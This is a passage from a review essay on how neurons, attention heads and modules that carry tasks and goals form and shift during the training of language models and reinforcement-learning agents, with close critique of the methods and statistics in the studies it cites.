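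Yao and colleagues compare their result to grokking, in which a network fits its training examples perfectly, then much later suddenly starts solving new ones. *A Tale of Two Circuits* (Merrill, Tsilivis and Shukla, 2023) studied this in networks with one hidden layer of 1,000 neurons. Each input was a list of 40 numbers, each 1 or −1. The correct output was the product of three of them, and the network had to learn which three by training on 1,000 examples.

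To find how many neurons mattered, Merrill and colleagues removed those with the smallest incoming weights first and stopped just before any prediction changed. During training, the number of remaining neurons fell by orders of magnitude as accuracy on new inputs jumped from chance to 100%. The networks in five runs ended with 6, 6, 6, 8 and 8 active neurons. Eight is enough to give each combination of the three relevant numbers its own neuron, and the researchers also constructed a solution with six. A solution with four exists, but none of the five runs produced it.

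The eventual winners' weights grew rapidly just before the jump, while those of the other neurons slowly shrank. A random control group of the same size showed no such growth. The other neurons could reproduce the network's predictions without the winners before the jump, but not after it.

Grokking shows why checkpoints should be matched on accuracy on new inputs rather than on the training examples. Training accuracy was perfect both before and after the jump, so matching on it would compare a network that had largely memorized its examples with one that had found the rule. Concentration may also have different causes in grokking and in Pythia. Merrill and colleagues attribute the drop in active neurons to weight decay, a penalty on large weights that dominates training once the errors on the examples are nearly gone. In Pythia, k50 kept falling after the models were already accurate on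 new sentences, and Yao and colleagues don't know why.

### Reporting which units matter

Checkpoint studies should report the overlap between groups as well as their sizes, because size alone doesn't show whether the same neurons remain. When k50 in the 1B model rose from 21 to 41, 20 of the original 21 neurons stayed in the group. In seed 3, the group grew from 12 neurons to 30, but none of the original 12 remained. In seed 4, only one of the original 35 remained.

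The attention heads in the 1B model changed more than the neurons did. The table shows the lower of each head's necessity and sufficiency. L15 H7 means head 7 in layer 15.

| Step | L15 H7 | L15 H2 | L13 H7 | Neuron k50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 49% | 31% | under 4% | 555 |
| 5,000 | 51% | 24% | 12% | 83 |
| 8,000 | 43% | 18% | 22% | 42 |
| 18,000 | 25% | 15% | 41% | 21 |
| 50,000 | 9% | 14% | 55% | 41 |
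| 143,000 | 4% | 14% | 67% | 31 |

The computation that carries the subject's number to the end of the sentence moved from layer 15 to layer 13. Many neurons that had sent their information through the old head came to send it through the new one, L13 H7. Another head already scored 49% at step 2,000, but researchers who found L13 H7 in the finished model and tracked only that head back through training would have missed this. They would have seen its score grow from almost nothing to 67%, and might have concluded that a specialized head had emerged from a diffuse process. Researchers can avoid this mistake by searching again at every checkpoint.

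The heads also don't show the same trend as the neurons. In the 1B model, the leading head's score was lowest (41%) at step 18,000, when the neuron count was also lowest. In the 410M models, between step 2,000 and the end of training, the leading head's score fell in eight of ten runs and its median fell from 69% to 54%, while k50 for neurons fell in all ten. So agreement became more concentrated in neurons and, by this measure, usually less concentrated in heads.

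Tigges and colleagues had earlier tracked circuit size in Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters on four tasks, including subject-verb agreement. At each checkpoint, they looked for the smallest circuit of heads and MLP blocks that preserved 80% of the model's performance. Circuit size was sometimes stable and sometimes fluctuated a great deal, with no clear pattern by model or task. This doesn't contradict the fall in k50, because these units are coarser, and an MLP block counts as one unit however many of its neurons the model relies on.

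They also asked whether the method of solving a task stays the same when the components carrying it out change. They tested this on completing "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". In the fully trained models, some attention heads detect that John appears twice, others use this to shift attention away from him, and a last group copies the remaining name or suppresses the repeated one. In Pythia-160M, one of the copying heads began copying after about 4 billion tokens of training and abruptly stopped after about 30 billion, while other heads took over.

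Tigges and colleagues then measured how much each of these stages depended on the expected type of head. The scores stayed fairly steady through training, generally above 50%, and above 70% for the final stage, so the method seems more stable than the heads that carry it out. But they tested only one task, and they began measuring only once every type of head had appeared, so they could not detect a different method that the model used before then.

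This is encouraging for research on goals, because a goal mechanism that moved from one head to another would still be the same mechanism in a useful sense. To recognize it, though, researchers need to test what the units do, for example by checking whether swapping their activity redirects the agent, rather than just compare unit numbers.

### When the overlap itself misleads

Measures of overlap can depend on trivial choices. In *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, Sheng and Fu (2026) trained transformers to predict the next step of short logical proofs. They compared an ordinary model with one that had 75% of its weights fixed at zero. They listed the ten attention heads with the most connections in each model's circuit, and the overlap between the two lists was 0.67 out of a possible 1.

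However, many heads had the same score, and the software broke ties by choosing the head with the lowest number. When Sheng and Fu broke ties at random, the overlap fell to 0.03, although neither the circuits nor the scores had changed. Suppose the same 200 heads tie for first place in both models. Choosing the ten with the lowest numbers gives identical lists, while choosing ten at random for each model gives lists with almost nothing in common. Neither result is much evidence about whether the models use the same heads.

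*Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) points out that rules for selecting a circuit can turn small score fluctuations into large differences in the circuit's structure. Ties are an extreme case, but a unit ranked just inside the cut-off at one checkpoint can also fall just outside it at the next without any real change. Researchers can estimate how often this happens by repeating the search on the same checkpoint with different inputs.

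Overlap between circuits also needs to be compared with the overlap expected by chance. When Sheng and Fu extracted a circuit twice from the same checkpoint, groups of connections overlapped by 0.78 to 0.80, but random selections of the same size overlapped by 0.75 to 0.77 in the sparse model. Circuit sizes were more reproducible than circuit contents, which is another reason to report the two separately.

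### What is already there at step zero

A network has some structure before it has learned anything. Li and Li (2026), in *Pre-carved Niches*, trained a 410M Pythia model twice. They ran attribution patching at every step, using the method Han and colleagues had applied to finished models. For each of 14 tasks, they selected the 983 neurons (1% of the total) with the highest positive scores, then measured the share of these neurons that each pair of tasks had in common.

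Two of the tasks required the model to choose a noun that agrees with a word such as "this" or "these", one using regular nouns and the other irregular nouns. At step zero, with random weights, these tasks already shared 15.3% of their neurons, compared with 1% for random groups. A third task, which put an adjective before the noun, shared less than 3% with either of the others.

The wording of the prompts probably explains much of this. Without an adjective, "this" or "these" is the last word the model reads before the noun. Even an untrained network responds differently to two different words, and it will use many of the same neurons to do so in both tasks. With an adjective, the last word is the same in both prompts of a pair. Neurons in Pythia's first layer receive only the current word as input, so their activations at that word are identical for the two prompts. Consistent with this,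 the adjective task had no attribution in the first layer, while that layer held 39% to 45% of the selected neurons in the other two tasks.

Li and Li treat the cause as unresolved. In one of their experiments, inserting a random word before the noun did not remove the first-layer neurons. This counts against this explanation unless the inserted words differed within each pair.

By step 85, the overlap between the regular and irregular tasks had reached 53.6%, about 54 times the chance level but only 3.5 times the value at step zero. Li and Li report a ratio of 12.7 because they divide by 4.2%, the average overlap at step 1 between the adjective task and the other two. This seems a poor baseline, since the adjective task, unlike the other two, could not use the first layer. The overlap between the regular and irregular tasks at step zero is a more natural baseline.

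Other measures also need this baseline. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025), Heap, Lawson and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia models with random weights. In many settings, standard interpretability scores for the resulting features were similar to those for trained models. A high score at a late checkpoint is therefore weak evidence that training produced the features.

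### Jumps in the first steps of training

Most of the increase in overlap that Li and Li observed came in bursts. In the run they analysed in most detail, overlap stayed between 13% and 16% for 17 steps, rose by about 7 percentage points at step 19, fluctuated for the next 60 steps, then rose by 15 points at step 80. The other run had similar jumps around steps 24 and 75.

The later jump was 20.4 standard deviations if the noise is estimated from the quiet first 17 steps, but 6.2 if it is estimated from the whole run. Both figures are large, but large single-step changes can evidently occur without lasting reorganization. Between steps 114 and 116, the overlap fell by 15 points and rose by 15 again, and Li and Li could not explain why. The rise at step 80 is more convincing because the overlap stayed above 50% through step 85. The other run jumped at a similar time, but this is weaker evidence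 than it would be if the runs had used different data. Both read the same text in the same order, so a particular batch could have caused both jumps.

The set of neurons shared by the regular and irregular tasks changed a great deal during training. Li and Li's counts imply that the tasks shared 405 neurons at step 24 and 518 at step 80, but that only 165 neurons were shared at both steps. They describe these 165 as at least 90% of the shared group from step 24 onwards, which doesn't fit their counts, since 165 is about a third of 518. More than 1,100 neurons entered or left the shared group at least three times.

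The results also depend on how the neurons are scored. Li and Li selected the neurons with the highest positive attribution. Selecting by absolute size, which also includes neurons that work against the correct answer, gave groups that shared at most about 44% of their members with the original ones. They used the signed score for all their main results and kept the two separate, which is good practice. But the choice changes over half of each group's members, so I would like to see the jumps under both scores.

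The study stops by step 165, about 0.1% of a full Pythia run and well before step 512, when Yao and colleagues' models still could not match verbs to subjects. It therefore describes how attribution becomes organized when a model is just starting to learn, and can't show whether that organization lasts. The two runs also differed in numerical precision and perhaps in other settings, so the cause of any difference between them is unclear. Overlap rose only among language tasks, the only kind on which the model was clearly improving, and stayed near its baseline for physical reasoning tasks, which suggests a link with learning. A longer run in which the model learned both kinds of task would be a better test.

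### Do groups settle before neurons?

In *Emergent Modularity in Pre-trained Transformers*, Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2023) tracked modular structure over a whole training run. They studied T5, an ordinary transformer, and Switch Transformer, which has some layers built as groups of neurons called experts. For T5, they used an algorithm to sort each layer's neurons into 16 groups. They then measured how well each neuron's activity predicted the answers to 576 yes-or-no questions, such as which of two senses a word had or whether a fact was true.

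They called a group functional if it held more of the best predictors than expected by chance. The table shows the share of T5's groups that were functional for three kinds of question.

| T5 network and grouping | Word senses | Facts | Language tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random weights, random groups | 1.6% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Trained weights, random groups | 25.2% | 6.1% | 0.7% |
| Trained weights, groups from the algorithm | 33.8% | 21.4% | 12.0% |

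Grouping the trained neurons at random reproduces most of the apparent twentyfold increase in modularity for word senses over an untrained baseline, so that part of the increase can't come from the algorithm's grouping. The grouping matters much more for language tasks. When noise affected more than about 6% of neurons, adding it to the groups harmed the fully trained T5 more than adding it to the same number of individually selected neurons.

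To see when this structure formed, Zhang and colleagues separately ranked the groups and the individual neurons by how well they predicted each answer, then compared the rankings at successive checkpoints. The correlation between rankings reached 0.9 after about 15% of training for groups, but only after about 75% for individual neurons. They conclude that a transformer first builds a coarse modular structure and then refines the neurons within it.

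Averaging over many neurons reduces noise, so groups should look stable sooner than single neurons. The random groups took longer to settle than the real ones, which suggests that averaging isn't the whole explanation. But the algorithm formed T5's groups from the last checkpoint, so it selected neurons that belonged together at the end of training. Switch Transformer's experts don't have this problem because they existed from the start, and they also settled earlier than its neurons. However, a network that its designers divided in advance can't show that an undivided one would organize itself in the same way.

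Rankings can also change slowly over many checkpoints even when neighbouring ones are highly correlated. If each ranking had a correlation of 0.9 with the one before and the changes were independent, the correlation with the original ranking would fall to about 0.35 after ten checkpoints. Comparing every checkpoint with the final one as well would show whether the groups had settled at 15% of training or were still changing.

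## Agents trained by reinforcement learning, and what carries over to language models

Most of the training runs discussed so far taught a network to predict text or classify images. Agents trained by reinforcement learning are more relevant here because their rewards depend on reaching an outcome. Researchers have examined the internals of several small agents that play simple games. Nearly all of this work studies finished networks, so it is better evidence of how goal-directed computation can be arranged than of how the arrangement changes during training.

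### A maze-solving network

*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) studied a network from the same project as the CoinRun agent. The network has 3.5 million parameters and takes an image of the maze as input. During training, the agent earned its reward by reaching a piece of cheese, which was always within the 5×5 squares at the top right of the maze. When the cheese was elsewhere, the agent sometimes went to it and sometimes headed for the top-right corner.

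The agent's choice depended on the maze. In mazes where the routes to the cheese and the corner diverge, Mini and colleagues used three distances to predict whether the agent would reach the cheese. Their predictions were right 82.4% of the time, compared with 71.4% for always guessing "cheese". The straight-line distance to the cheese mattered even after they accounted for the number of steps, although only the steps affect how soon the agent can get there. This behavior looks more like the context-dependent heuristics that Belrose and Pope describe than like a single goal.

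A layer about halfway through the network has 128 channels, each a 16×16 map of the maze. The researchers inspected these maps and found 11 channels that track the cheese's location. In 200 mazes, they replaced the activity of these channels with activity from another maze and checked whether the most likely action changed at the point where the routes diverge. It changed in 40% of cases when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, and in 11% when it was in the same place.

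They could also redirect the agent by setting one of the layer's 32,768 activations to a high value. The agent often walked to the corresponding part of the maze and ignored the real cheese. To measure this, they removed the cheese and calculated the geometric mean of the agent's probabilities for each step of the direct path to a square. In 13×13 mazes, the average over all squares was 0.647 when they changed one channel and 0.695 when they changed all 11. With these probabilities at every step, the agent would complete ten steps without a detour 1.3% of the time with one channel changed and 2.6% with all 11. Moving the real cheese worked better than either edit, which suggests that the network also tracks the cheese in ways the researchers did not find.

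Mini and colleagues describe the network's goals as "redundant, distributed, and retargetable". Changing one activation can redirect the agent even if the agent doesn't need that activation to find the cheese. Suppose later layers add up 11 copies of the cheese signal, each with a strength of 1. Erasing one copy leaves 10/11 of the signal, so the agent still finds the cheese. Writing 5.5 into one copy at an empty square creates a signal half as strong as real cheese, which may be enough to attract the agent when there is no cheese in the maze.

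The single activation is also less of a "goal neuron" than it sounds, because each target square requires a different activation. The part that can steer the agent anywhere is a whole channel of 256 activations. The researchers chose the value 5.5 by trying several on one maze, and it could be stronger than the signal from real cheese. A low k50 would be better evidence of localization because k50 also tests necessity.

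It is also unclear whether these channels make the agent favour cheese or only register where it is. Mini and colleagues calculated how the layer's activity changed when they added cheese to a maze. Subtracting this change from the layer's activity often had the same effect on behaviour as hiding the cheese, which fits the idea that the channels only register its location. Researchers can't settle the question by giving the agent different goals in the same maze, because it takes no instructions.

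The channels also carry information other than the cheese's location. Replacing their activity with activity from another maze changed the action probabilities by 1.26% when the cheese was in a random place in the other maze, and by 0.88% when it was in the same place in both mazes. These figures are averages over all the open squares in 30 mazes.

### Plans inside Sokoban agents

In the puzzle game Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto marked squares but can't pull them, so one careless push can make a puzzle unsolvable. Researchers have studied Sokoban agents with a recurrent network that performs three rounds of computation before each move. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024) found that one such network, with 1.29 million parameters, holds a plan in its activations and that the plan improves with more computation.

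*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) explains much of how this happens. It classifies 59 of the network's 96 channels as path channels, which mark future movements on a map of the board. For example, high activity on a square in a "right" channel means the agent will push a box on that square to the right. The other 37 channels mostly hold short-term information, such as the next move or the positions of the targets.

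Erasing what the path channels had stored from earlier steps lowered the share of puzzles solved by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37 channels. Erasing 37 randomly chosen path channels lowered it by 41.3%, so the larger number of path channels doesn't explain the difference. These figures don't show how many path channels the agent needs. If the losses from erasing individual channels add up to the total loss, erasing a random 63% of the channels will cause about 63% of that total on average, whether one channel is responsible for all of it or every channel contributes equally.

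The next move is much more localized than the plan. Four channels, one for each direction, pass the move to the network's output, and the researchers could change the agent's move in 99.7% of cases by editing them. A study that scored only the next action could therefore find these channels and conclude that goal pursuit is highly concentrated, although they hold little more than a command such as "step left".

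The network builds its plan by extending paths forward from the boxes and backward from the targets. Obstacles produce negative activity that spreads back along a path and removes it. Where two paths compete, the stronger suppresses the weaker. The same weights do this anywhere on the board. The network partly resembles Carlsmith's slot and engine, since some channels mark the targets and a search process finds routes to them, but the search process is specialized for pushing boxes. Researchers could test how separable the two parts are by writing a false target into the target channels and checking whether the network plans a route to it.

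Taufeeque and colleagues consider the agent a mesa-optimizer, a trained network that pursues a goal through its own internal reasoning. They found the same kinds of planning weights in four other training runs, so the mechanism is not unique to one network.

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied a similar agent and also examined checkpoints. They trained linear probes to predict, for each square, how the agent or a box would next move there. Adding the probes' directions to the network's activity could make the agent follow a longer route than it normally would. This worked in 90% to 99% of attempts for the agent's own route and 56% to 81% for a box's route, depending on the layer. Random directions worked in at most 34%.

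They then tested a checkpoint every million steps for the first 50 million of the 250 million training steps. The better the probes could decode a plan from a checkpoint, the more additional puzzles the agent solved when given five extra steps to think. This fits the claim that the agent uses the plan, but it is weaker evidence than the interventions because many abilities improve together early in training. Probes alone can't show whether planning became more localized.

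### Modularity that emerged and modularity that researchers induced

*Modularity in NEAT Reinforcement Learning Networks* (Munn and Gallagher, 2022) tracked modularity over time. NEAT evolves networks by mutating and recombining the best ones, changing their connections as well as their weights. Munn and Gallagher ran it 20 times on each of three tasks: making a two-legged robot walk, landing a spacecraft and swinging up a jointed pendulum. The best networks' average modularity ($Q$) rose over the generations in all three tasks. For the robot and the pendulum, it kept rising after performance had levelled off.

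Nobody rewarded modularity in these runs, so it emerged in that sense. But it could be a side effect of how the networks grow. If two inputs each connect to the same two outputs, no division of the network has a $Q$ above 0. NEAT usually adds a neuron by splitting a link in two. Doing this once to each of the four links raises the best $Q$ to 0.28, even though every input still influences every output. Munn and Gallagher also suspect that NEAT has a built-in bias towards modular networks. A comparison with networks grown by random mutations, without selection for performance, would show how much of the rise in modularity comes from growth alone.

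Generations also differ from checkpoints, because the best network in one generation does not necessarily descend from the best in the previous one. When Munn and Gallagher added a reward for modularity to the walking task, $Q$ rose further but performance did not significantly improve.

Other evolved networks became modular only when connections had a cost. *Evolutionary robotics as a modelling tool in evolutionary biology* describes an experiment in which networks had to recognize objects on the left and right of an eight-pixel retina. The two sides can be processed separately, but selection for performance alone produced non-modular networks. Clune, Mouret and Lipson (2013), in *The evolutionary origins of modularity*, found that also selecting for low connection costs made the networks significantly more modular. The cost depended on connection length, so the layout of the inputs might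 have helped. But a 2012 version of the paper reports that modularity still reached $Q = 0.35$ with randomized input positions.

Soligo, Ferraro and Boyle (2025), in *Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules*, applied a similar penalty to reinforcement learning. Their agents moved around tiny grids, either to reach a goal while avoiding moving obstacles or to reach the correct one of two keys. Each agent's network had two hidden layers of 32 neurons. The researchers gave every neuron a position and penalized each connection according to its length and the size of its weight. They periodically swapped neurons' positions to shorten important connections. They then pruned the smallest weights and trained the network further without the penalty.

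They measured structural modularity by isolation. For a module $C$,

$$I(C) = \frac{W_{\text{int}}}{W_{\text{int}} + W_{\text{ext}}},$$

where $W_{\text{int}}$ is the total size of the weights inside the module and $W_{\text{ext}}$ is the total size of those that connect it to the rest of the network. A network's isolation is the average over its modules. In the earlier four-neuron example, each group has 0.9 inside and 0.2 leading out, so the isolation is 0.82.

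Their second measure, correlation alignment, asks whether neurons that are strongly connected are also active together. The researchers grouped the neurons once by weights and once by correlated activity, then compared the groupings with the adjusted Rand index. In its standard form, this is

$$\mathrm{ARI} = \frac{S - E}{M - E}.$$

$S$ is the number of pairs of neurons that share a group in both groupings, $E$ is the number expected by chance, and $M$ is the number of pairs that share a group within a single grouping, averaged over the two groupings. In the four-neuron example, the weights group A with C and B with D. The index is 1 if activity gives the same groups and −0.5 if it groups A with B and C with D instead.

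Both measures rose as the researchers strengthened the penalty. The absolute values are somewhat inflated, because the algorithm that identified the modules merged groups to maximize the sum of the two measures. The increase is still informative, because the same algorithm processed every network. At the point where modules appeared, the average return had fallen by 11.4% in the two-dimensional obstacle task, 12.5% in a three-dimensional version and 0.8% in the key task. Pruning and the penalty had also removed about 90% or more of the parameters.

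The modules corresponded to directions of movement. To test this, Soligo and colleagues disabled modules by setting all their parameters to −50. Disabling one module reduced forward and backward moves by 83% in a three-dimensional network, and disabling one in a network for the key task reduced up and down moves by 95%. Parameters of −50 are very unnatural, but general damage would probably not have affected one axis so selectively.

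Reversing the sign of a module's parameters made the agent move the wrong way. In the key task, among up and down moves that ended an episode, successes outnumbered failures 37 to 1 in the original network and 9 to 1 with the module disabled. With the module's signs reversed, failures outnumbered successes 103 to 1. In the three-dimensional network, reversing a module's signs lowered the return by 73%, while disabling the module lowered it by 36%.

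Each of these modules uses the goal's position along one axis to choose moves along that axis. The modules are real functional parts, but they divide goal pursuit by axis rather than separating the goal from the means of reaching it. In the key task, both modules also kept using the input that identifies the correct key, however strong the penalty was.

Researchers can also build modules into an agent from the start. In *Modularity benefits reinforcement learning agents with competing homeostatic drives*, Dulberg, Dubey and colleagues (2022) built an agent that had to keep four internal quantities, similar to hunger and thirst, near their ideal levels. It had a separate network for each quantity and added up the networks' scores for each action. Halfway through training, the researchers fixed one quantity at an unfamiliar value. The modular agent still controlled the other three, while a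 single network with about as many parameters did not clearly recover. This suggests that using separate networks for separate goals can be useful, but it doesn't show that training would create that separation.

A built-in module may also fail to do the job its designers intended. *Recurrent Modular Structure in Spiking Neural Network Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes agents that balance a pole on a cart. Their networks had intermediate modules between a controller and the modules that select actions, as well as direct connections that bypassed the intermediate modules. Without the direct connections, the agents scored between 10 and 32, compared with 22.8 for random play, so the intermediate modules alone were not enough to produce a working policy.

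### Which results should carry over?

Language-model agents differ from these small agents in at least five ways that could affect modularity or localization. The table lists a prediction for each.

| Condition | Small agents | Language-model agents | Prediction for language models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting weights | Random | Trained on text | Training reuses existing units, and old tendencies persist |
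| Pruning and connection costs | Present in some studies | Usually absent | Weights do not become much more modular |
| Goals | Usually one, set by the reward | Many, stated in the prompt | Units that hold the goal separate from units that pursue it |
| Actions | A few moves | Text and tool calls | Modules do not correspond to simple types of action |
| Plans | Held in activations | Partly written out | Activations hold less of a long plan |

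The persistence of old tendencies has the most direct support, though the evidence is only behavioural. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 12 maze agents to reach objects with a particular colour and shape, then trained copies of each to reach a second object. The agents kept their preferences for the first object's features after the second stage, even when the second object lacked those features. When the two objects shared a feature, the agents developed a much weaker preference for the second object's new feature than they otherwise would have. The order of training could therefore change an agent's final preferences.

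Brown and Young also predicted these preferences well with a model that had only a few variables. A compact description of behaviour doesn't require a compact mechanism, so a goal realist who hopes to find those variables inside the network may not find them. Their first training stage was also reinforcement learning, which is quite different from learning to predict text.

Arghal and colleagues suggest that useless keys distracted their language-model agent in a grid world because it had learned to associate keys with progress in games. They could test this by giving the useless object a meaningless name. Whether reinforcement learning reuses a model's existing units is a separate question, and answering it requires comparing the model's internals before and after that training.

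The prediction about connection costs has been tested mainly in small networks, where it holds fairly well. Without such a cost, the modules in Soligo and colleagues' networks were much less isolated, and Clune and colleagues' networks were less modular. NEAT is an exception, but it can add neurons and connections, whereas reinforcement learning normally leaves a language model's architecture unchanged. Golechha and colleagues' experiment shows only that direct pressure for modularity also works in a language model. The prediction also applies only to modularity, not localization. In Yao and colleagues' models, subject-verb agreement came to depend on far fewer neurons without any connection cost.

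*Guiding Neuroevolution with Structural Objectives* (2019) attributes to Kashtan and Alon the hypothesis that modularity evolves when the overall goal changes rapidly but its subgoals stay the same. Prompts often have this structure. For example, fetching a cup and posting a letter both require an agent to see and move around. But *Neural Modularity Helps Organisms Evolve to Learn New Skills* notes that the effect appears only at certain rates of change and may not appear in some types of network.

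Soligo and colleagues' key task is the closest example in a trained agent, because an input tells the agent which key to reach. Both movement modules used this input, but they had to because either key could require movement along either axis. A proper test would be to train the same network on one goal and on many, then compare how separable the goal is from the rest of the computation. A language model may have learned to represent instructions separately before reinforcement learning begins, so the test would also need to measure the starting checkpoint.

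Results from small agents give some support to the idea that modules reflect the available actions. Soligo and colleagues found separate modules for different axes of movement in their grid tasks, but only one module in the video game Pong, where the paddle moves along a single axis. An agent that writes software has no comparable axes. Its modules, if it has any, might correspond to tools, stages of work, or something harder to name.

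Limiting a language model to a few actions may not make its computation easy to locate. Arghal and colleagues' agent had only four moves, yet copying activations at one layer never changed its choice. This is a poor test of the action space's effect, because the agent also differs from small reinforcement learning agents in size, earlier training and use of written reasoning. A better test would be to train copies of one language model in the same environment, with some choosing from a short list of commands and others writing free-form instructions.

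Written reasoning may matter most for measurement. A Sokoban agent can keep a plan only in its activations, while a language model can write its plan down and read it back. If it does, its activations should hold less of the plan, and Arghal and colleagues' probe results give this prediction some support. After the model had reasoned, the probes were better at predicting its next one to four moves but worse at predicting five or more.

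However, the researchers took the later activations from the tokens just before the model's answer, where it needs only the next move. The rest of the plan could be in the activations at earlier tokens. Researchers could test whether written reasoning causes the difference by comparing the same model with and without it.

A written plan also affects ablation results. If researchers remove the units that formed the plan after the model has written it down, the model may still follow the text, and the units will look unnecessary. If they remove the units before the model starts reasoning, it may write a different plan or none at all. Running both ablations, and editing the written plan while leaving the units intact, would show how much the model relies on the units and how much on the text.

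## Language models trained by reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning might build new goal-directed machinery in a language model or redirect machinery the model already has. Finding out requires comparing the model's internals before and after training. The value neurons described earlier were found in a finished model, so they could not settle this question. Five studies have examined activations or attributions both before and after training, with mixed results. All five used models that write a single answer to a mathematics or coding problem. None of them, including the newest, from September 2026, involved tools or an environment that changes as the model acts, so the results are only indirect evidence about agents.

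Most of the models learned through group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common reinforcement-learning algorithm. For each problem, GRPO samples a group of answers and gives answer $i$ the score

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \mathrm{mean}(R)}{\mathrm{std}(R)},$$

where $R_i$ is its reward. Training then makes answers with positive scores more likely and those with negative scores less likely. If 4 of 16 answers are correct and earn a reward of 1, each correct answer scores 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58.

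### Attention heads that come and go

*Thinking Sparks!* used two methods, GRPO and supervised fine-tuning (learning to copy written solutions), to train a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics problems. Every 100 training steps, it used edge attribution with integrated gradients to extract a circuit of attention heads and MLP blocks. The paper calls a head emergent if it is in the trained model's circuit but not in the original model's.

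Supervised training added many heads to the circuit. About half of them had appeared by step 100, and most remained at the end. Under GRPO, the number of new heads rose and fell with the reward, and few of them lasted. One circuit, from step 2,500, had a single emergent head.

The researchers interpret this as a search in which GRPO tries out heads and prunes those that don't help. But GRPO scores answers rather than individual heads, and some of the turnover may be noise in attributions near the cut-off. In the main comparison, the learning rate was 40 times higher for supervised training than for GRPO, which could explain part of the difference between them.

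The GRPO pattern only partly recurred in Llama-3.2-1B. Attention heads again became active and then inactive, but after step 500 GRPO activated many more of them, spread over the early and middle layers, which the researchers describe as closer to the effect of supervised training. They suggest that GRPO sharpens a compact circuit in a model that is already good at mathematics but has to build broader skills in a weaker one.

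They also ablated heads in two models trained by distillation, which is supervised training to imitate a larger model, in this case a reasoning model. In each test they set 5 to 10 heads to zero. The table shows the percentage of problems solved on two years of AIME (a mathematics competition), GPQA (graduate-level science questions) and AMC (an easier mathematics competition).

| Model and ablated heads | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | GPQA | AMC |
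|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, none | 30.0 | 26.6 | 18.6 | 66.2 |
| 1.5B, emergent heads | 26.6 | 16.6 | 17.1 | 59.0 |
| 1.5B, heads from the original model's circuit | 30.0 | 23.3 | 12.1 | 53.0 |
| 1.5B, heads for trivia questions | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 7B, none | 40.0 | 43.3 | 35.3 | 81.9 |
| 7B, emergent heads | 53.3 | 46.6 | 35.8 | 78.3 |
| 7B, heads from the original model's circuit | 53.3 | 43.3 | 37.3 | 83.1 |
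| 7B, heads for trivia questions | 50.0 | 50.0 | 34.3 | 79.5 |

In the 7B model, removing the emergent heads raised the AIME 2024 score from 40.0% to 53.3%. The researchers suggest that some new heads impair the model's performance. But AIME has only 30 problems, so the gain amounts to four problems, and removing either of the other groups of heads produced a similar gain. The simplest reading is that none of these groups was necessary and that the scores are noisy.

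The 1.5B results are not much more specific. Removing heads from the original model's circuit hurt GPQA and AMC scores more than removing the emergent heads did, and removing the trivia heads destroyed performance on every benchmark. In a pilot test on AMC that used mean ablation instead of zero ablation, removing either the emergent or the original heads lowered the score from about 60% to about 50%.

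In the same paper, Qwen3-8B's circuit contained many more heads when the prompt turned off written reasoning, although the weights were the same. If training changes how often or how fully a model reasons in writing, the number of heads in its circuit could change between checkpoints for that reason alone.

### Stronger and less concentrated attributions

Zhang, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning Enhances Activation Intensity and Diversity in the Internal Circuitry*, compared four supervised models of about 7 billion parameters each with the same models after further training. For three of them, the further training was online reinforcement learning, in which the model learns from answers it has just generated. Two of these used GRPO and one used a related algorithm, PPO. The fourth used direct preference optimization (DPO), in which the model learns from stored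 pairs of better and worse answers.

They treated each attention block and each MLP block as a single unit and used gradients to estimate how setting a connection between two units to zero would change the model's loss. Their three measures are as follows, where $W_{oi}$ is the estimate for the connection from unit $i$ to unit $o$.

- **Activation intensity** is the average of $|W_{oi}|$ over all connections and problems.
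- **Information complexity** is $-\sum_b p_b \log p_b$, where $p_b$ is the share of all the values of $|W_{oi}|$ that fall into bin $b$ of a histogram.
- **Distribution kurtosis** is the kurtosis of $W_{oi}$ on each problem minus 3 (the value for a normal distribution), averaged over problems.

They applied these measures to three sets of mathematics problems, using excerpts of up to four different lengths from the models' answers. The following counts are based on the results in their main table.

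| Change after training | Online reinforcement learning | DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Intensity rose | 26 of 30 comparisons | 3 of 11 |
| Complexity rose | 24 of 30 | 6 of 11 |
| Kurtosis fell | 27 of 30 | 11 of 11 |

Every comparison for online reinforcement learning followed the trend when the excerpts were longest, at half the average length of an answer. All three exceptions for kurtosis occurred in one model pair with the shortest excerpts.

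Of these measures, only kurtosis tracks concentration. Intensity measures the size of the attributions, not how they are distributed across connections. Complexity is harder to interpret because it is low at both extremes. It is zero when attribution is spread evenly, because every connection falls into the same bin. It is also close to zero when one connection has all the attribution, because nearly all connections then fall into the bin for zero.

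Zhang and colleagues emphasize that DPO did not consistently raise intensity or complexity, and they attribute this to its reliance on stored answers, which encourages less exploration. But DPO lowered kurtosis every time, by 9% to 18%, so attribution became less concentrated under DPO too, though usually by less than under online training. The algorithm's effect is also hard to separate from the model's, because there was only one DPO pair and it came from a different model family.

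Zhang and colleagues also tracked a 3-billion-parameter model through online training at two sampling temperatures, which control how random the model's answers are. At the lower temperature, intensity rose more, kurtosis fell more, and accuracy reached 51.2%, compared with 36.5% at the higher one. They take this as evidence that the internal changes cause the improvement. I don't find it convincing, because temperature affects how well training works overall, which could explain both the internal measures and the accuracy. Comparing the two runs at checkpoints with equal accuracy would be a better test.

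### Can the methods explain the disagreement?

The two results conflict less than they seem, because they have different baselines. *Thinking Sparks!* compares GRPO with supervised training from the same starting point. Zhang and colleagues compare a supervised model with the same model after reinforcement learning. GRPO could add fewer heads than supervised training and still spread attribution more widely than before reinforcement learning. The methods also differ in four other ways.

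| | *Thinking Sparks!* | Zhang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
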